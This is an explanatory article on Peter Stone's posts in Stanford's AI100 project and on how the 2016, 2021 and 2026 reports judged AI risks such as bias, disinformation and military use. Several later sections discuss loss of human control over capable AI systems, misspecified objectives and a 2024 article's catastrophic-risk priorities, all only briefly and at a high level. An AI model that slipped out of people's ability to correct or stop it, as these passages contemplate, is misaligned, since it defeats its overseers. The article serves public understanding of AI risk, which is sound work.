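# Peter Stone, the AI100 Standing Committee and the 2021 Report "Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms"

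## What AI100 is and the posts Peter Stone has held in it

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a project at Stanford University that publishes a report on AI and its effects on society every five years. Three have come out so far, in 2016, 2021 and 2026. A new panel of experts writes each report, and a standing committee sets the panel's questions and picks its chair. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who works on robotics and machine learning, chaired the panel that wrote the 2016 report and chaired the standing committee when it commissioned the 2021 report.

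### Origins

AI100 grew out of a one-year study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was AAAI's president in 2008-09, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. According to *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), the memo that set out his plans for AI100, one group on the panel studied near-term opportunities and concerns, another studied more speculative long-term outcomes, and another studied legal and ethical questions. The groups met in February 2009 at the Asilomar conference center in California, where most participants were optimistic about what AI would bring.

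Horvitz came away thinking that many of the questions were too big for one meeting. He wanted a program that would keep returning to them for a hundred years and build on an archive of its earlier work. He thought a university would be the most stable home for it, so he took the idea to Stanford in early 2014, and Stanford accepted that June. The project launched in December 2014, according to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018), an article Stone wrote with Barbara Grosz of Harvard University, the standing committee's first chair. Cosmic Log's *Report says AI's promises and perils are getting real* (2021) traces the funding to a gift from Horvitz. The money is an endowment, and Horvitz's slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), describe it as lasting as long as Stanford exists.

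The 2014 memo, written before the first panel met, suggested eighteen topics, including privacy, law, warfare and the slow spread of useful AI into healthcare. Horvitz thought such delays and missed opportunities would probably continue to outweigh the harms some people feared. But he also included loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an important AI system. He wanted researchers to study whether this could happen and how to make it less likely, and he argued that the public's anxieties needed an answer even if they were unwarranted. He also wanted to know how well researchers had predicted past advances in AI.

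### Who decides what

The standing committee runs AI100. Its membership rotates, and a faculty director at Stanford handles administration. Every five years the committee decides what the next report should examine, sets this out in a document called the charge, and recruits a study panel. The panel spends about a year assessing the field and writing the report, and is responsible for its content. Horvitz's plan calls for the committee to get the findings to people who can use them once the report is published.

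The committee began with seven members, according to UBC News' *Computer science professor helps launch 100-year study on Artificial Intelligence* (2015). By 2021 it had thirteen, including several from ethics and the social sciences.

For the 2016 report, the committee had expected to spend several years on planning, but it shortened the schedule because AI was attracting so much public attention within months of the launch. The committee recruited Stone as panel chair, and together they picked the other sixteen members. The committee also chose the theme. It considered a general survey of the field and a close study of a single technology or industry, then settled on life in cities, where many AI technologies were likely to come together. It limited the theme to North American cities because the panel had too little time to cover cities everywhere properly.

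After that, the panel made the choices. Stone and his colleagues decided which parts of city life to cover over a series of online meetings. They drafted the sections during a full-day session in February 2016 and revised them until they were satisfied that a general reader could follow the text. They met again in July to agree on the main messages.

A panel's charge can also determine what its report leaves out. Grosz and Stone explain that military uses of AI were outside the scope of the 2016 report because the committee had chosen city life as its focus. The committee expected later panels to take up the subject, and the omission does not reflect the panel's judgment of military AI.

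In 2021 Stone was on the Standing Committee rather than the study panel. The committee wrote the panel's charge and recruited Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, to chair it. In a December 2021 interview for The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence*, Stone said the committee set the study's intellectual direction, invited the panel's chair, and then worked with the chair to find the other members.

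Stone is not an author of the 2021 report in the ordinary sense. The citation in AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) names Littman and the sixteen other panel members, but nobody from the standing committee. The technical reports listed in Stone's CV, UT Austin's *Research Statement*, include the 2016 report but not the 2021 one. However, the committee wrote the preface, which Stone signed as chair, and a credit line on the report's website lists the standing committee and the study panel together as authors. That line is best read as covering the whole publication, including the preface.

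Stone and his sixteen co-authors are responsible for the forecasts and judgments of risk in the 2016 report, and Littman's panel is responsible for those in the 2021 report. Stone helped choose the 2021 report's questions and panel members, and he had some influence on its text. In its acknowledgments, the panel thanked the committee for detailed comments on everything from tone to individual words, and gave Stone particular credit for negotiating solutions when contributors disagreed. It did not say what the disagreements were, so readers cannot trace any given passage to him.

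Some people have moved from a study panel to the Standing Committee. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Milind Tambe, a computer scientist, were both on Stone's 2016 panel and later served on the committee. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, helped write the 2021 report and then joined the committee while Stone was still its chair, according to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *AI Research takes a long view on perils and prospects*. Stone took the same path, but he chaired both bodies.

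### The three reports

| Report | Published | Study panel chair | Standing committee chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* | September 2016 | Peter Stone | Barbara Grosz |
| *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* | September 2021 | Michael Littman | Peter Stone |
| *AI Goes Mainstream* | November 2026 | Michael Wooldridge | Sheila McIlraith |

The 2016 report, Stone, Brooks and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out on September 1 of that year and went onto a preprint server in 2022. It covers eight areas of life in a typical North American city:

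- transport
- robots for homes and services
- medicine and care
- teaching and learning
- policing and other security work
- communities with few resources
- jobs and workplaces
- entertainment

For each area, the panel looked back fifteen years and forward another fifteen, to about 2030. It concentrated on specialized systems, which developers build for one application. It spent little time on general AI, which could handle a wide range of intellectual tasks and which the panel thought was much further off.

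Littman's panel had a wider remit. Its report, released on September 16, 2021, covers AI's effects on people around the world and answers fourteen questions. Twelve are standing questions, which the committee hoped later panels would answer again so that readers could compare the answers over time. The panel also reviewed the 2016 report and noted what had changed. Stone, Littman and Russ Altman, AI100's faculty director, led an online launch event on September 28, according to *AI100* (2021) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which hosts the project.

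The committee, under Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, commissioned the third report, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, from a panel chaired by Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford (Stanford HAI, *AI Goes Mainstream*, 2026). It covers the five years in which generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, went from research preview to daily use by a large part of the world's population. The panel answered the twelve standing questions and added two longer studies of particular topics. In *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, Smith (2026) writes that the panel compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments, as the standing questions were meant to allow.

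### Stone's posts, with dates

Stone's first post was chair of the 2015-2016 study panel. In 2018 he succeeded Grosz as chair of the standing committee, and Grosz stayed on as a member. Stone gives the year but not the month in *Peter Stone's Timeline*.

The records conflict on when that term ended. UT Austin's *Service*, a list of Stone's professional roles, lists him as committee chair from 2018 to 2025. But *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), an April 2024 article that Stone co-signed, already describes him as past chair. It names Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University as chair and McIlraith as chair-elect.

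The 2024 article is the better evidence because it dates from the time in question and carries the names of all three people who held or were about to hold the post. The year 2025 on the service list could mark the end of Stone's membership of the committee rather than his time as chair, or it could be a mistake. Since The Brown Daily Herald still described him as chair in December 2021, the handover to Conitzer must have happened between then and April 2024.

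| Period | Stone's post in AI100 |
|---|---|
| 2015-2016 | Chair of the first study panel |
| 2018 to some point between December 2021 and April 2024 | Chair of the standing committee |
| April 2024 | Past chair of the standing committee |

AI100 confirms that McIlraith now chairs the committee. It is unclear whether Stone is still an ordinary member. UT Austin's *Long Bio*, which dates from after he became head of the computer science department in September 2025, lists the committee chairmanship among his past roles and includes no current AI100 role. He may have left, but such a biography could easily omit an ordinary committee seat.

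Stone also worked in industry for part of his time as committee chair. He became executive director of Sony AI America, a research arm of Sony, in November 2020, and he signed the preface to the 2021 report with both his university and Sony affiliations. He has been chief scientist of Sony AI since July 2024.

### What Stone said AI100 was for

Stone told The Brown Daily Herald that AI100's mission was to raise awareness of the most important issues in AI among audiences including policymakers, researchers and the general public. Finland's prime minister, Juha Sipilä, invited Stone to discuss the 2016 report, and Stone spoke in February 2017 when Sipilä announced a national AI strategy. Grosz and Stone also credited the report with helping to shape a series of workshops sponsored by the White House science office. These examples come from the people who ran the project, and they show that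 officials paid attention to the report but not that it changed any policy.

Many other organizations were publishing reports on AI by then. In UT Austin's *As AI Becomes Ubiquitous, There are Risks, Says New AI100 Report* (2021), Stone argued that this one was valuable because its authors are "AI insiders", people whose main work is to build AI or study its influence on society, and because the study is longitudinal. He expected a report on the same subject every five years for at least a century, and he called the 2021 report a "wonderful template" for future panels because they could take up its questions again.

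The reports are also partly meant to counter the hype around AI with an accurate picture from people close to the field, according to AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021). The article is an account of a session on AI100 at a major AI conference, which IJCAI's *AI Futures* records that Stone and Mary Gray of Microsoft Research moderated. It does not attribute this view to any one speaker, but Stone and Grosz had expressed a similar one in 2018. They hoped that the first report would replace ideas from science fiction with something more realistic, and they explained that the panel had deliberately given little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic.

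This approach depends on insiders being good judges of which positions are excessive. They know the technology well, but they can share the same blind spots. AI100 has since raised this problem itself. When Wooldridge presented the third report at Stanford in November 2026, the program included the question of why the field's insiders had underestimated how far AI would get by training models with more computing power and data.

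## How the standing committee set up the 2021 report

In 2018, two years after the first report, Stone and Barbara Grosz acknowledged several weaknesses in it. The shortened schedule had left the study panel with less variety of fields and countries than they wanted, and some readers had noticed. The report was also limited to North American cities and left out military AI. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics at the University of Toronto, joined the second panel. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises* (2021), she said the first report had concentrated on technical progress and treated risks only briefly.

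The committee spent much longer preparing the second study, and it fixed most of these problems at least in part.

### The 2019 workshops

The committee first added members from the social sciences and humanities, then invited researchers and practitioners around the world to propose workshops that would inform the next report. It received more than 100 proposals and funded two workshops, which took place in 2019. In the preface to the 2021 report, the committee describes the workshops as a response to feedback on the first report.

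"Prediction in Practice" was about AI systems that predict what people will do, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It focused on settings where the data and models leave out the social circumstances behind people's decisions. "Coding Caring" was about using AI in the care people give one another, and how gender and working relationships affect that care.

The workshops also included people unlikely to sit on a study panel. Caregivers and people from start-ups took part, according to AIhub. The organizers invited people who had built AI for high-stakes uses and asked about their experience maintaining it as part of a larger system. Two of the twelve organizers, Morgan Currie of the University of Edinburgh and Karen Levy of Cornell University, later joined the study panel.

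### The charge and the panel

The committee drew on the workshops when it wrote the charge, which it called "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life: Hopes, Concerns, and Directions". The title reflected its interest in AI that affects people in personal and important matters such as loans, criminal sentences and healthcare. In the charge, the committee also suggested the standing questions and called for the review of the 2016 report.

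The date of the charge is unclear. The preface gives it as summer 2019, but the label next to that date reads "2020 Charge". Both could be right if the committee drafted the charge in 2019 and issued it in 2020, before the panel started work that fall. One of them could also be a mistake.

The COVID-19 pandemic prevented Michael Littman's panel of seventeen from meeting in person. The members had a little under a year to finish, which was still a tight schedule for writing because the extra time had gone into planning the study.

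The panel drew on a wider range of fields than the first one. Littman says in Brown University's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021) that almost half the members were social scientists, and that he was pleasantly surprised by how much they knew about AI. Streiff had written in *Two Workshops, a Report, and a 100-Year Study of AI and Society* (2020) that the study was expected to bring in scholars from philosophy, anthropology, sociology and critical studies. The panel included the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman, as well as legal scholars and economists.

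The change in geography was smaller. Five of the seventeen members listed an affiliation outside the United States: two in Britain and one each in Canada, Japan and Australia. None listed one in Africa, Latin America, China or India, although the report covered the whole world.

The second report also only partly filled the gap on military AI. The panel used it as a case study in its answer on what governments should do, and the committee noted in the preface that opinions were still changing. Smith reports that military AI became a main finding only in 2026, when the third panel included it among twelve key takeaways.

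### The fourteen questions

The twelve standing questions and two workshop questions fall into five groups.

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Progress and opportunities | SQ1: Which pictures show important progress in AI and its influence?<br>SQ2: Which advances matter most?<br>SQ3: Which open grand challenges are the most inspiring?<br>SQ9: Where are the most promising opportunities? |
| Human and machine intelligence | SQ4: How much better do we understand human intelligence?<br>SQ5: What are the prospects for more general AI?<br>SQ12: Does "building in how we think" work as an engineering strategy in the long run? |
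| Dangers and social effects | SQ10: Which dangers are the most pressing?<br>SQ11: How has AI affected socioeconomic relationships? |
| The public and institutions | SQ6: How have public attitudes changed, and how should experts inform the public?<br>SQ7: What should governments do to ensure responsible development and use?<br>SQ8: What roles should universities and companies have? |
| Workshop topics | WQ1: AI predictions about people<br>WQ2: AI in caring for people |

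SQ12 refers to an old argument among AI researchers over whether to design systems around human ideas of how thinking works or to use general learning methods with more data and computing power. The answer affects how much progress a panel expects from scaling, so SQ12 is closely tied to SQ5, on general AI.

Individual members took charge of particular questions. Hadfield led the work on SQ3, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, and she saw the answer as part of a shift in the field's goals. Researchers had mostly aimed for performance targets on standard tests, and she thought they were now also setting goals for how AI should cooperate with people and deal with social norms.

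Answers to the standing questions are harder to score than the first panel's work. In its charge to the 2015-2016 study panel, the committee had asked for possible advances over the next fifteen years, so readers can check the results in 2030. None of the standing questions has a date. Several are about what is "most important" or "most pressing", which is reasonable to ask experts, but a different answer five years later could mean either that AI has changed or that the new panel has different priorities.

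### How the comparison works

Eric Horvitz, AI100's founder, explained the reason for repeating questions by remarking that it takes at least two points to define a line. Comparing two reports can show which way AI is moving, as well as its state at a single moment. Sheila McIlraith, then a committee member, gave the same explanation to the Schwartz Reisman Institute.

The 2016 panel had not answered the standing questions, so the 2021 answers were the first in the series, and readers had to wait until 2026 for a second set to compare them with. The committee relied on annotations to connect the 2016 and 2021 reports.

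*Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa, Berger and colleagues, 2021) explains that the panel added notes to the 2016 text wherever it thought a comparison with the new report would be useful. Online, the notes appear as links and as text that pops up when a reader hovers over a passage. Some highlight how the two reports use words such as "bias" and "privacy". A separate page summarizes the broader differences, including the first report's exclusion of military AI and the second's comments on national security.

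The annotations clearly show what the 2021 panel thought had changed. They are less useful as an independent check on the 2016 report, because the panel chose which passages to annotate. Stone was also in an unusual position, because he chaired the committee that commissioned this review of his own 2016 panel's work. But the 2021 panel published clear criticisms of the 2016 report, so there is no sign that Stone's position protected it.

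The 2026 panel kept the twelve standing questions and dropped the two workshop questions. Stanford HAI describes the twelve as the same questions, although McIlraith said in 2021 that the committee could modify them over time.

Readers can now compare two sets of answers, but different people wrote them. The 2026 panel had twelve members, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. One of them, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, had also been on the 2021 panel. Julie Shah, a roboticist at MIT, is an author of both the 2016 and 2021 reports. One returning member can explain what an earlier panel meant, but that isn't enough to show whether the answers changed because AI changed or because the panel did. The committee could better distinguish these causes by having some former members answer the questions again on their own, or by asking each panel for forecasts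 with dates and probabilities.

### Stone's part in the work

The evidence of what Stone did is limited and mostly concerns the committee as a whole. The abstract of the AI100 report names him as chair of the committee that developed the fourteen questions. The panel's acknowledgments also mention his help in settling disagreements. No published account identifies him as the author of a particular question, and the idea behind the standing questions came from Horvitz.

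Russ Altman, AI100's faculty director, and Jacqueline Tran coordinated the work of the committee and the panel. Hillary Rosner, with help from two others, provided writing and editorial support. Stone therefore acted more like a commissioning editor who also mediated disputes than like an author.

The panel wrote that differences of opinion were "not-uncommon" and bound to arise in such a varied group. The committee said in the preface that the report reconciles some of these perspectives and sets others side by side. Where the panel settled on one wording through mediation, readers can't tell whether a cautious sentence reflects shared uncertainty or a compromise between confident people who disagreed. The difference matters especially for a question like the prospects for general AI. A short record of how members split on each question would have solved this without making the report much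 longer.

### The case for insiders

Stone valued AI100 partly because its authors are insiders. He and Grosz had given a reason for this in 2018, citing the philosopher James Moor's observation that people in ethical arguments usually agree about values and disagree about facts. If Moor is right, experts can improve public debate by clarifying the facts about AI.

This is a good argument for including people who know the technology, and the 2021 panel's mix of fields made it stronger. Littman pointed out that people from many areas now count as AI experts. But the argument assumes that insiders have the facts right, and in the same article Grosz and Stone called a general-purpose AI capability "science fiction". Several standing questions are also about values as much as facts. For example, whether deepfakes or biased decisions are the more pressing danger depends partly on whose harm a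 person worries about most.

Insiders can also have a stake in the answers. Three of the seventeen members of the 2021 panel listed company affiliations: Guy Berger at LinkedIn, Craig Boutilier at Google and Hiroaki Kitano at Sony AI, where Stone also worked. The panel had to say what governments should do about AI (SQ7) and what role companies should have in developing it (SQ8), and the answers could affect all three employers. University researchers had interests too, since the report recommended more public investment in data and computing resources. The published affiliations are worth knowing when reading these two answers, but they don't show that anyone's employer influenced the text.

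### Reactions in 2021

Much of the published reaction came from people connected with the project. Horvitz told Brown University that he was impressed with the panel's insights and that the report did "a great job" of describing where AI was and where it was going. Hadfield welcomed the report's greater concern with risk. In an interview with The Brown Daily Herald, Sloman said the main takeaway was the "mixed reception" AI was getting in society. These comments show what the participants thought they had achieved, but they aren't independent reviews.

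Outside coverage was favorable but included little criticism. In *Second Report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the Computing Community Consortium, a US group that promotes computing research, Wright (2021) called the study unique because of its insider authors and its hundred-year plan. The committee gave the same two reasons in its preface. GeekWire, a technology news site, led with the report's message that people needed to pay attention to everyday uses of AI and its abuse.

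### The AI Index

After the 2016 report, AI100 also began the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI research, technical progress and effects on society. The Index is now an independent project at Stanford HAI. Its ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), has nine chapters on subjects from technical performance and the economy to medicine and public opinion.

The two projects have different purposes. The Index can show how test scores or investment changed from year to year, and readers can check the numbers. It can't settle which danger is the most pressing or whether general AI is a realistic prospect, because those questions need judgment. Measurement is also falling behind, as Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure them.

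The projects have also shared people and evidence. Erik Brynjolfsson and James Manyika were on the Index's original steering committee and on the AI100 standing committee in 2021, and Terah Lyons was on the Index's steering committee and the 2021 study panel. The standing committee used the Index when it wrote the panel's charge. Agreement between the two projects is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

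The Index has a clear advantage in timing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, fourteen months after the second AI100 report, and no study panel reported on the systems that followed until 2026. Constantin notes that the third panel warned that its report would "be out of date by the time you read it".

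## How the assessment of risk changed from 2016 to 2021 and after

### The 2016 verdict

Peter Stone's panel wrote near the start of its 2016 report that it had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It contrasted this finding with the more fantastic predictions in the popular press. It reasoned that nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intentions, or was likely to in the near future.

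This verdict covers only imminent threats and leaves the more distant future open. The panel was mostly looking ahead to 2030. The reason given for the verdict also covers only machines with aims of their own. A system without any intentions could still do great harm if people depended on it and couldn't correct its mistakes.

The panel worried more about how governments would react to AI. It expected pressure for tougher rules and thought that misunderstandings could turn people against technology that would benefit them. It called inappropriate regulation a "tragic mistake" and warned that badly informed rules could stifle innovation or drive it to other countries. It also thought regulating AI in general was misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from one use to another. It still recommended building up AI expertise at every level of government, removing obstacles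 to research on fairness and security, and spending more on studies of AI's social effects.

The panel thought algorithms might make fairer decisions than a typical person, but it considered keeping discrimination out of their data a deep technical challenge. It acknowledged that predictive policing could lead police to target innocent people, but argued that well-deployed tools could reduce human bias.

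The 2016 report predicted that AI would replace tasks rather than whole occupations in the near term. It also said it was not too soon to debate how to share the economic gains.

Legal responsibility was a harder problem. Courts usually award compensation only for injuries that the defendant could have foreseen, but an AI system may behave in ways its designers never expected. The panel feared that a court might then hold the wrong person liable, or hold nobody liable and leave the victim without compensation.

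### The dangers the 2021 panel put first

In AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?*, Michael Littman's panel opens with a few sentences on loss of control and on machines that can spy and kill at scale. It devotes the rest of its answer to what it calls "subtler dangers", which it thought were already present.

The 2021 report's discussion of AI's dangers began with techno-solutionism, the belief that AI can solve any problem when it is only a tool. The panel reasoned that each advance makes it more tempting to use AI for social problems, and that solving a small problem this way can create a larger one. For example, software that speeds up social services can become rigid and shut out migrants and others who don't fit its categories.

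People may also choose an algorithm because they assume it will be less biased than a person. The panel's counterexample was Amazon's recruiting tool, which the company dropped in 2018 because it had learned from past hiring data to favor men. Such bias can also reinforce itself. If people's prejudices affect which search results they click on, a system that learns from those clicks will reflect the prejudices in its rankings, which will then influence what other people believe.

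The Amazon case supports the panel's point about bias but also shows that a company can find a fault and act on it. The panel's later examples are more worrying because the people affected may be unable to discover the fault.

Several of those examples appear under what the panel called a statistical perspective on justice. The panel worried that people would mistake a probability for a fact. Suppose a risk score correctly indicates that 60 percent of defendants with a certain profile will commit another crime. A judge who treats them all as future criminals will be wrong about 40 percent of them. The panel pointed out that a system could report how confident it is in each prediction, but judges and officials might still misuse the figure.

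Its main example from policing was PredPol, software that predicts where and when crimes will occur. A 2016 case study of one US city found that this approach predicted a disproportionate amount of crime in areas with more non-white and low-income residents. Stone's panel had hoped that well-deployed prediction tools would reduce bias. The case study is evidence that a tool trained on biased records can increase it, though it does not prove that well-deployed tools cannot reduce it.

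The panel also explained how bias can enter through proxies, seemingly innocent facts that stand in for something else. An audit found that one résumé-screening tool linked good job performance most strongly with being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. Among European borrowers, loan risk correlated with whether a person used a Mac or a PC, a proxy for wealth. A lender that uses such facts might predict repayment more accurately but still break the law if those facts also correlate with race. Applicants who don't know what data the lender used will struggle to bring a claim, and the panel thought existing US employment law was very hard to apply to algorithms.

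The panel gave less evidence on disinformation. It described deepfake videos, which show people doing or saying things they never did, and automated accounts that spread false news and make a view look more popular than it is. It feared that arguments about what is real would turn into arguments about who gets to decide, and that powerful interests would often win. But this part of its answer was mostly a warning about what could happen, and it gave no example of an election or a public decision that AI had changed.

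In medicine, the panel explained, companies tend to build one system, such as a tool that predicts when a patient will get worse, and sell it to many hospitals. The system may fail where doctors order tests differently, and it may become less accurate as practices change. Hospital staff are poorly equipped to notice these problems, so they can swing between ignoring the system and trusting it when it is wrong. The panel noted that this was already a central concern in 2016.

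The panel then gave an example of how better average performance could hide unequal results. In a recent study, an algorithm had identified melanomas more accurately than doctors, but it had been trained mostly on images of light skin. Black Americans' five-year melanoma survival rate was already 17 percentage points lower than white Americans'. The panel said the algorithm could widen this gap, but did not claim that it had.

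### Misspecified objectives and loss of control

The panel's passage on loss of control is only two sentences long. The panel said that losing meaningful control of AI becomes more concerning as systems grow more capable and society builds them more fully into its infrastructure. It then mentioned research on making AI less dependent on explicit objectives, which it called "easily misspecified".

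An objective is misspecified when it differs from what its designers want. An algorithm from the health-services company Optum, which the panel described elsewhere in SQ10, is a good example. Its designers wanted to find patients who would benefit from extra care. They had the algorithm consider each patient's future cost to the healthcare system, because sicker patients usually cost more, and kept it from considering race.

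The trouble was that care for Black patients cost an average of $1,800 less per year than care for others with the same medical needs. Consider two equally sick patients, one white and one Black, and a program that offers extra care to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. If the white patient's predicted cost is $11,000, the Black patient's would be $9,200 at the average gap. The white patient gets extra care and the Black patient does not. (Only the $1,800 comes from the panel; the other figures are illustrative.)

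Both predictions could be perfectly accurate. A better model or more data would not solve the problem, because the algorithm would only become better at predicting cost. The designers have to notice that cost and need differ, and then change the objective.

The panel presented the Optum case as an example of racial bias and did not connect it to loss of control, but the two problems are related. People could correct the Optum algorithm once someone had found the fault. The same kind of error would be much more dangerous in a system that people could not easily stop, either because it was very capable or because hospitals, banks or power grids relied on it.

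The research the panel cited comes from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. One idea behind this work is that an AI system should remain uncertain about what people want and keep learning from them. Such a system would have a reason to accept correction, because correction would help it learn about its real task. The panel called these efforts new and did not say whether they would succeed.

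### From possible harms to actual ones

When the 2021 panel annotated the 2016 report, it thought the biggest change was that many harms were "no longer hypothetical". According to Littman and colleagues, the first panel had often balanced a possible harm with an abstract description of a better future that people could reach "through careful deployment". The 2021 panel thought this was no longer enough, and it also rejected the idea that the harms were merely technical problems to solve.

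The annotations highlight this change in the two reports' use of "bias", "privacy", "security" and "safety". The panel's summary of them does not define the old and new meanings, but the texts give some idea of the difference:

- **Bias:** The first panel treated bias largely as a problem of keeping prejudice out of data. The second also blamed the choice of objective, the people using the results and the society that had produced the data.
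- **Privacy:** By 2021, the panel was also concerned about machines that could spy on people at scale.
- **Security:** The second report extended the subject to national security and competition between countries.
- **Safety:** One of the main challenges in 2016 was building safe and reliable hardware for vehicles and service robots. In 2021, the panel was also worried about software that makes decisions about people's medical care or freedom.

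The second panel had many more social scientists, which must explain some of this difference. But the dates of the examples suggest that the evidence had changed too. Amazon dropped its recruiting tool in 2018, and news of the Optum algorithm's bias broke in 2019, so Stone's panel could not have known about either case. The claim that harms were no longer hypothetical is therefore well supported for hiring and healthcare, but weaker for disinformation and melanoma diagnosis, where the second panel itself wrote mainly about potential harm.

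### Government action and military AI

The two panels also differed on government. Stone's panel was especially worried that governments would regulate badly. In AI100's *Conclusions*, Littman's panel wrote that government institutions were "still behind the curve" and would need a sustained investment of time and resources. The panel wanted governments to regulate the most influential uses of AI and to teach AI in schools so that the next generation would understand it.

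In its answer on government, SQ7, the panel reported that more than 60 countries had started national AI initiatives since 2016, but few had passed laws specifically about AI, apart from rules on data. The panel saw promise in impact assessments, in which an organization studies the likely effects of an algorithm before using it.

Both panels wanted governments to know more about AI, and the 2021 panel did not ask for one set of rules covering every use. The main difference was that the 2016 panel worried more about hasty regulation, while the 2021 panel worried more about regulation that came too late.

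In its case study of military AI, the panel noted that only Belgium had passed a law on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human action once activated. The panel also noted that US defense spending had contributed to some of the most important recent advances in AI, and that feelings about military uses were affecting what some researchers chose to work on.

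Military AI is especially hard for governments to regulate. A government can act mainly as a regulator of hiring software, but it also buys weapons and often funds their development, and it may fear that any limit it accepts will help a rival. The panel observed that countries increasingly saw AI and the "AI race" as matters of national security.

### Did the 2021 panel change the verdict on humanity?

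The 2021 panel never directly answered the question that Stone's panel had answered, and readers can find support in its report for different conclusions.

Some evidence suggests that "Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms" overturned the 2016 verdict. The panel wrote that AI had reached an "inflection point" and that it was now urgent to think seriously about the risks, and it mentioned machines that could kill at scale. The tone is more worried than in 2016, when the panel contrasted its own view with sensational press coverage.

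The urgent risks in the 2021 panel's conclusions are deepfakes, discrimination and unaccountable algorithms that could mislead or physically hurt people. These are serious harms, but none threatens humanity as a whole. The panel did not say in its answer on dangers or in its conclusions that such a threat had become imminent.

A reader could also conclude that the 2021 panel did not change the 2016 verdict. Its summary of the annotations does not mention the 2016 sentence on humankind. The panel wrote that AI was still far short of full human-like intelligence, and AI100 notes in the summary of its answers that media coverage often exaggerates AI's potential at both the positive and negative extremes. Stone's 2016 panel could have agreed with both statements.

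The passage on loss of control is the best evidence that the panel qualified the verdict. The panel treated the concern as legitimate and growing, and cited research on it rather than science fiction. It also changed the explanation of how things might go wrong. The 2016 panel had been reassured that no machines had long-term goals of their own. The 2021 panel wrote about capable systems with badly chosen objectives, built deep into society, which could be dangerous without having intentions in any human sense. Its answer on grand challenges is consistent with this change, since it named AI whose decisions fit complex human values as an important research goal.

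The 2021 panel did not dispute the 2016 verdict that the threat was not imminent, but it gave readers a reason to take the longer-term danger seriously. This was a small qualification of two sentences, with no date or probability that a government could use to decide how much effort to put into the problem.

### What Stone signed in 2024

In April 2024, Stone made a much stronger statement in "Now, Later, and Lasting", which he wrote with Eric Horvitz, Vincent Conitzer and Sheila McIlraith. The paper said the next several decades might be a turning point for humanity comparable to the industrial revolution. It also addressed the growing split between researchers who focus on AI's present harms and those who focus on its long-term dangers, and argued that both were critically important.

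They set out ten priorities:

1. **Scientific foundations:** Study what AI systems can and can't do, and why new abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow.
2. **Safety, reliability and equity:** Spend more on research into these problems, and encourage companies with the largest models to share their methods and results.
3. **Regulation:** Use audits, good practice and law to make developers report and deal with new capabilities.
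4. **Disinformation:** Develop ways to trace and mark content, and consider new laws that also protect civil liberties.
5. **Resources:** Give university researchers better access to data, computing power and models.
6. **Universities:** Reduce the loss of academics and top students to industry.
7. **Jobs and the economy:** Monitor the effects on work and pursue technology that spreads prosperity.
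8. **Diplomacy:** Work toward global norms with all countries, including authoritarian ones.
9. **Deep currents:** Study slower effects on people and culture, such as psychological dependence on AI companions.
10. **Catastrophic outcomes:** Investigate the worst things AI could cause and prepare safeguards against them.

In the tenth priority, the authors warned, for example, that someone might use AI to design proteins for a fast-spreading pathogen. Society might also drift into dependence on AI that it could not escape, or into "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". They wanted researchers to simulate such threats and "red team" them by playing the attacker to find weaknesses. They also called for laws to keep powerful AI systems off the market if they fail to meet due diligence standards.

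Stone's emphasis changed greatly after the 2016 report. In that report, his panel told readers not to worry about an imminent threat to humankind and expressed concern about laws that would hold AI back. Eight years later, Stone was calling for serious work on catastrophic risks and for laws that would block some AI systems altogether.

The two texts do not strictly contradict each other. A danger can deserve research and law without being imminent, and the 2016 panel had objected only to badly informed regulation. The 2024 article did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was or when it might happen, and it described its recommendations as broad and meant to start discussion.

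The article is good evidence that by 2024 Stone was willing to tell the public that irrevocable loss of control deserved priority. It can't show how much his private view had changed, because he was one of seventeen authors in 2016 and one of four in 2024, and each text may reflect compromises. Horvitz had included loss of control in AI100's plans in 2014, so the idea may have come from him. The article also doesn't show what Stone thought of the risk in 2021. ChatGPT and other powerful models were released between 2021 and 2024 and could have influenced all four authors.

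### The 2026 findings

The third panel put risks near the center of its 2026 report. Smith lists twelve takeaways from the report, including that cybersecurity has become a major area for the abuse of AI, where powerful systems might cause real-world harm. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that the panel reported AI systems finding serious security flaws in code. This ability helps both people who defend computer systems and people who attack them.

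In 2021, SQ10 did not include cyberattacks among the dangers of AI. The panel mentioned cybersecurity mainly as something AI could improve, for example at banks. The cases available to the panel supported its list of pressing dangers well, but the list omitted a risk that became a headline finding within five years.

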